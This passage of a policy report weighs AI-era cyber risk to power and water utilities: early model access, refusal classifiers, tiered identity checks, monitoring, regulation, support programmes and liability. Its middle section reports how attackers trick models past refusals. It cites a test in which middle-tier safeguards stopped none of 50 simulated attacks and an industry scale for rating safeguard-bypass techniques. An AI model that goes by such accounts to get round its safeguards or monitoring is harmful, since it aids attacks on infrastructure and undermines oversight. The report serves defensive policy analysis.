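The public figures don't show how many fixes Glasswing's partners installed. Todd reports that fewer than half of the partners Anthropic surveyed even disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and the large backlog of unrepaired open-source flaws supports that.

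The head start probably helped much more with browsers and operating systems, whose makers can send fixes to most users automatically. Utilities' offices use that software too, and most intruders enter through the office. Glasswing may therefore have made it harder to get into a utility without making the controllers inside much safer. If Anthropic had instead released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had those four months as well.

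Early access is harder to defend as fair. A private company decides which organisations get it, and a controller maker left out may have to compete with one that can advertise a thorough AI search of its products for vulnerabilities. Whether a European grid company gets the highest level of access depends partly on the US government.

A utility or supplier that builds its security checks around one developer's model could also be in trouble if the price rises, the terms change or a government intervenes. It can reduce this dependence by keeping its own records and making sure another model could do the same checks. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this work. That arrangement would also answer some of the objections about fairness.

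### Refusals, identity checks and monitoring

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can sometimes write prompts that get a model to comply anyway. Anthropic therefore adds *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like an attack. It also studies patterns of use afterwards to find misuse that the classifiers missed.

A request to find a flaw in software can be worded the same way whether it comes from the owner or a thief. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5, it set them to block an especially wide range of such requests. The extra safeguard it added in June stopped the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more ordinary programming work.

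Identity checks are meant to keep AI models from refusing genuine defenders' requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's public models block most cyber work, while vetted users face fewer restrictions. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and whether the applicant can strengthen other people's security.

Todd describes a test that compared these levels using simulated multi-stage attacks. The safeguards stopped the public model at the first request every time. At the lowest level of vetted access, they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. At the middle level, which is for organisations that test other people's defences, they stopped none. The model succeeded in 34 of those 50 attempts, the same rate as without safeguards.

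At the middle level, Anthropic still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption. For other actions, it relies on approving the right organisations and noticing misuse. An intruder who took over an approved engineer's computer might also get the engineer's access, and the Binance attackers showed how patiently some groups will work to do that.

Monitoring also requires the developer to keep data. Organisations in the programme have to allow this, though Anthropic planned later in the autumn to offer some customers a way to avoid it. A water company may be reluctant to let an outside firm store details of its network, since they would be valuable to an attacker.

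The public cases suggest that these controls catch some attackers, but often late. In 2025 Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored campaign only after the attackers had tricked Claude and used it against about 30 targets. The intruder in Monterrey used both Claude and OpenAI's models, and the details are public because Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files. RAND's trial found that refusals slow people down, but half of the participants with AI never received one.

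None of the intrusions in Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse involved its most capable models, which may mean that restricting access to those models worked. The evidence is weak because Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed. None of these controls work on a model that an attacker has downloaded.

Developers and governments also disagree about which failures are serious, as the June dispute showed. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for techniques that get past safeguards. The scale would rate each technique by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A technique that exposes only flaws other models can find would score low. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle if someone other than the developer can check the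 scores.

### Laws in force and laws on the way

American grid companies must follow security standards that NERC, an industry body, writes and a federal regulator enforces. Violations can cost a company more than $1 million a day. One standard gives owners 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or plan some other protection. An owner can therefore comply and still leave a flaw open for 70 days or more, but in 2025 the median industrial flaw had a public exploit after 24 days.

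NERC's standards cover the high-voltage grid and larger power stations, but generally not local distribution networks. A 15-megawatt generator like the one attacked in Britain would normally be too small to be covered. Exempting one such generator is reasonable, but a hundred of them together have a capacity of 1,500 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor. If they all depend on one contractor, an attacker might be able to stop them all at once, and a rule based on the size of each site does not cover that risk.

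American water utilities have no comparable federal standards. A 2018 law requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, every five years. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to add cyber security to routine inspections, but withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued.

A separate American law from 2022 will make infrastructure owners report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Those duties begin only when CISA's rule takes effect, and CISA postponed it from October 2025 to May 2026. Reports would help investigators notice when several sites have the same problem, but only if owners recognize the attacks. The owner of the smaller Polish heat and power plant mistook one for a contractor's error.

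The European Union's main cybersecurity law is the NIS2 directive, which covers energy, drinking water, waste water and many other sectors. It requires organisations to manage their cyber risks, give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Countries must set the maximum fine for the most important organisations at €10 million or more, and managers can be personally liable. Each country had to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but most were late. The directive usually exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and low turnover, including many small utilities.

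The EU also has a cyber security code for cross-border electricity flows. It requires repeated risk assessments for individual companies, countries, regions and the EU as a whole, which makes it better suited than most rules to finding equipment that many companies share. The code has been in force since June 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages over several years.

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to strengthen rules from 2018. The bill would extend regulation to managed service providers, let regulators designate other critical suppliers, and require organisations to give a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours. The main changes would close some of the gaps in the regulation of suppliers, but they are not aimed at small generators like the one that stopped in July.

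The rules for AI developers are looser. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up voluntary testing. Developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls on Anthropic instead, so the scheme's voluntary status may protect developers less than it appears to.

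| Measure | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| NERC grid standards (US) | In force | Local networks and most small generators |
| Incident reporting law (US) | Passed in 2022, but depends on CISA's final rule | Attacks that owners mistake for faults |
| NIS2 directive (EU) | In force, with many national laws late | Most small organisations |
| Electricity cyber security code (EU) | In force since 2024, in stages | Focuses on cross-border electricity |
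| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Introduced in November 2025 | Small generators |
| Executive order on AI models (US) | In force, but voluntary for developers | Developers that don't take part |

### Help for utilities in 2026

Some small utilities lack the staff to comply with the law, and several programmes now offer them help. In August the White House started Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that gives Texas water systems free security services from 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that a state agency runs the pilot, with the EPA and CISA as federal partners. The organisers may extend it to other states. Six months is long enough to find exposed controllers but not to replace many of them, and someone will have to maintain the new tools after the pilot ends.

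The June executive order also called for a clearinghouse where AI companies, infrastructure operators and the government could coordinate the search for flaws and the release of fixes. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. S&P Global (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is separately paying for security assessments at publicly owned power utilities.

Anthropic began a programme for critical infrastructure on 8 October. It provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to 11 companies that already protect or equip utilities, including Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Working through these companies is sensible, because few utilities could make good use of a powerful model on their own. But *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) points out that Anthropic hasn't said who will pay for the computing, or how the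 companies will test fixes without interrupting service. Anthropic also admits that infrastructure systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", according to *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026).

The consulting company Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute have set up a foundation to strengthen American utilities' defences. Sabin lists it among several recent efforts to lower costs for infrastructure operators. DEF CON Franklin, a project that grew out of the hacker conference DEF CON, began pairing volunteer security experts with small water utilities in 2024. Volunteers can change default passwords and list equipment for free, and this is some of the most valuable work. But they can't respond to alarms every night for years, and a utility that uses them has to trust strangers with sensitive details.

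These programmes are small compared with the number of utilities. StateScoop reports, for example, that Anthropic offers state, local and tribal governments up to $15 million in credits, with a limit of $100,000 for each smaller government. At $100,000 each, the credits would reach 150 governments, while the United States has about 50,000 community water systems.

Government support has also been unsteady. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the government spent the previous year cutting resources at CISA, the agency that would normally lead this work.

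### Who should pay, and who should be liable

The best argument for making utilities pay for the harm that attacks do to other people is that utilities control the most dangerous conditions. Only the utility can take a controller off the internet or make sure that staff can run the plant by hand, and it has less reason to do either if it expects others to cover the loss. Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to spend much more on security after a successful attack than before it. Liability would give them a reason to act earlier.

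Security has fixed costs, which are harder for small water utilities to cover. If a proper upgrade costs $500,000 (an invented figure), a utility serving 8,000 people must raise $62.50 per person, while one serving 800,000 needs about 63 cents. The small utility's customers may also be poorer. Fining it after an attack would take money from the people who had just lost their water.

It makes sense for equipment makers to pay for flaws in their own products, because they have the source code and one repair can protect every customer. Utilities can't easily reward makers for writing better code, because they can't inspect a controller's software before buying it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act follows this reasoning. Since September 2026 it has required makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 it will require new products to be designed securely and to receive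 security updates, usually for at least five years.

Five years is short for a controller that may run for 20. Longer duties would raise prices, and some makers might leave the market. Makers can also fairly object to paying when an owner ignored a fix or connected a controller directly to the internet against their advice.

Supporters of making AI developers liable argue that developers profit from a technology that makes attacks cheaper, while everyone else pays for the damage. They add that developers know before release what a model can do, and alone decide when to release it and with what safeguards. Liability would give developers a financial reason to delay a release until the safeguards are ready.

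A victim suing an AI developer could rarely prove which model wrote an exploit, or that the attacker would have failed without it. Liability would also fall most heavily on American companies that keep records and report misuse, and hardly at all on a foreign developer whose model anyone can download. A levy on all large developers would not require this proof, but it would reward careful developers less than liability would.

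Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000 for its free scanning service for open-source software, according to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026). The cap leaves volunteer maintainers with most of the risk if they act on a mistaken report, though few companies would offer a free service with unlimited liability.

Taxpayers have the strongest reason to pay for a utility's security when the attacker is a foreign state. Expecting five waterworks operators to hold off a military intelligence agency is about as unreasonable as expecting a town to buy its own air defences. Security also benefits many people besides a utility's own customers, so a utility acting alone will tend to spend too little on it. Taxpayers often end up paying anyway, as when the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan after the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

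Public money can also reward neglect if the owners who did the least to protect their systems receive the most. Governments could reduce this by attaching conditions, such as paying for a gateway or a spare controller only after the utility has taken its equipment off the internet. Disconnecting the equipment takes a few days' work, so even a utility with little money could qualify.

Each of these groups can prevent a different part of the harm, so making any one pay for everything would leave the others with little reason to act. Makers could pay to repair their products and owners could pay for basic precautions, with taxpayers covering what small utilities can't afford. The share AI developers should owe is the hardest to decide, because nobody has measured how much of the damage from attacks is due to their models.
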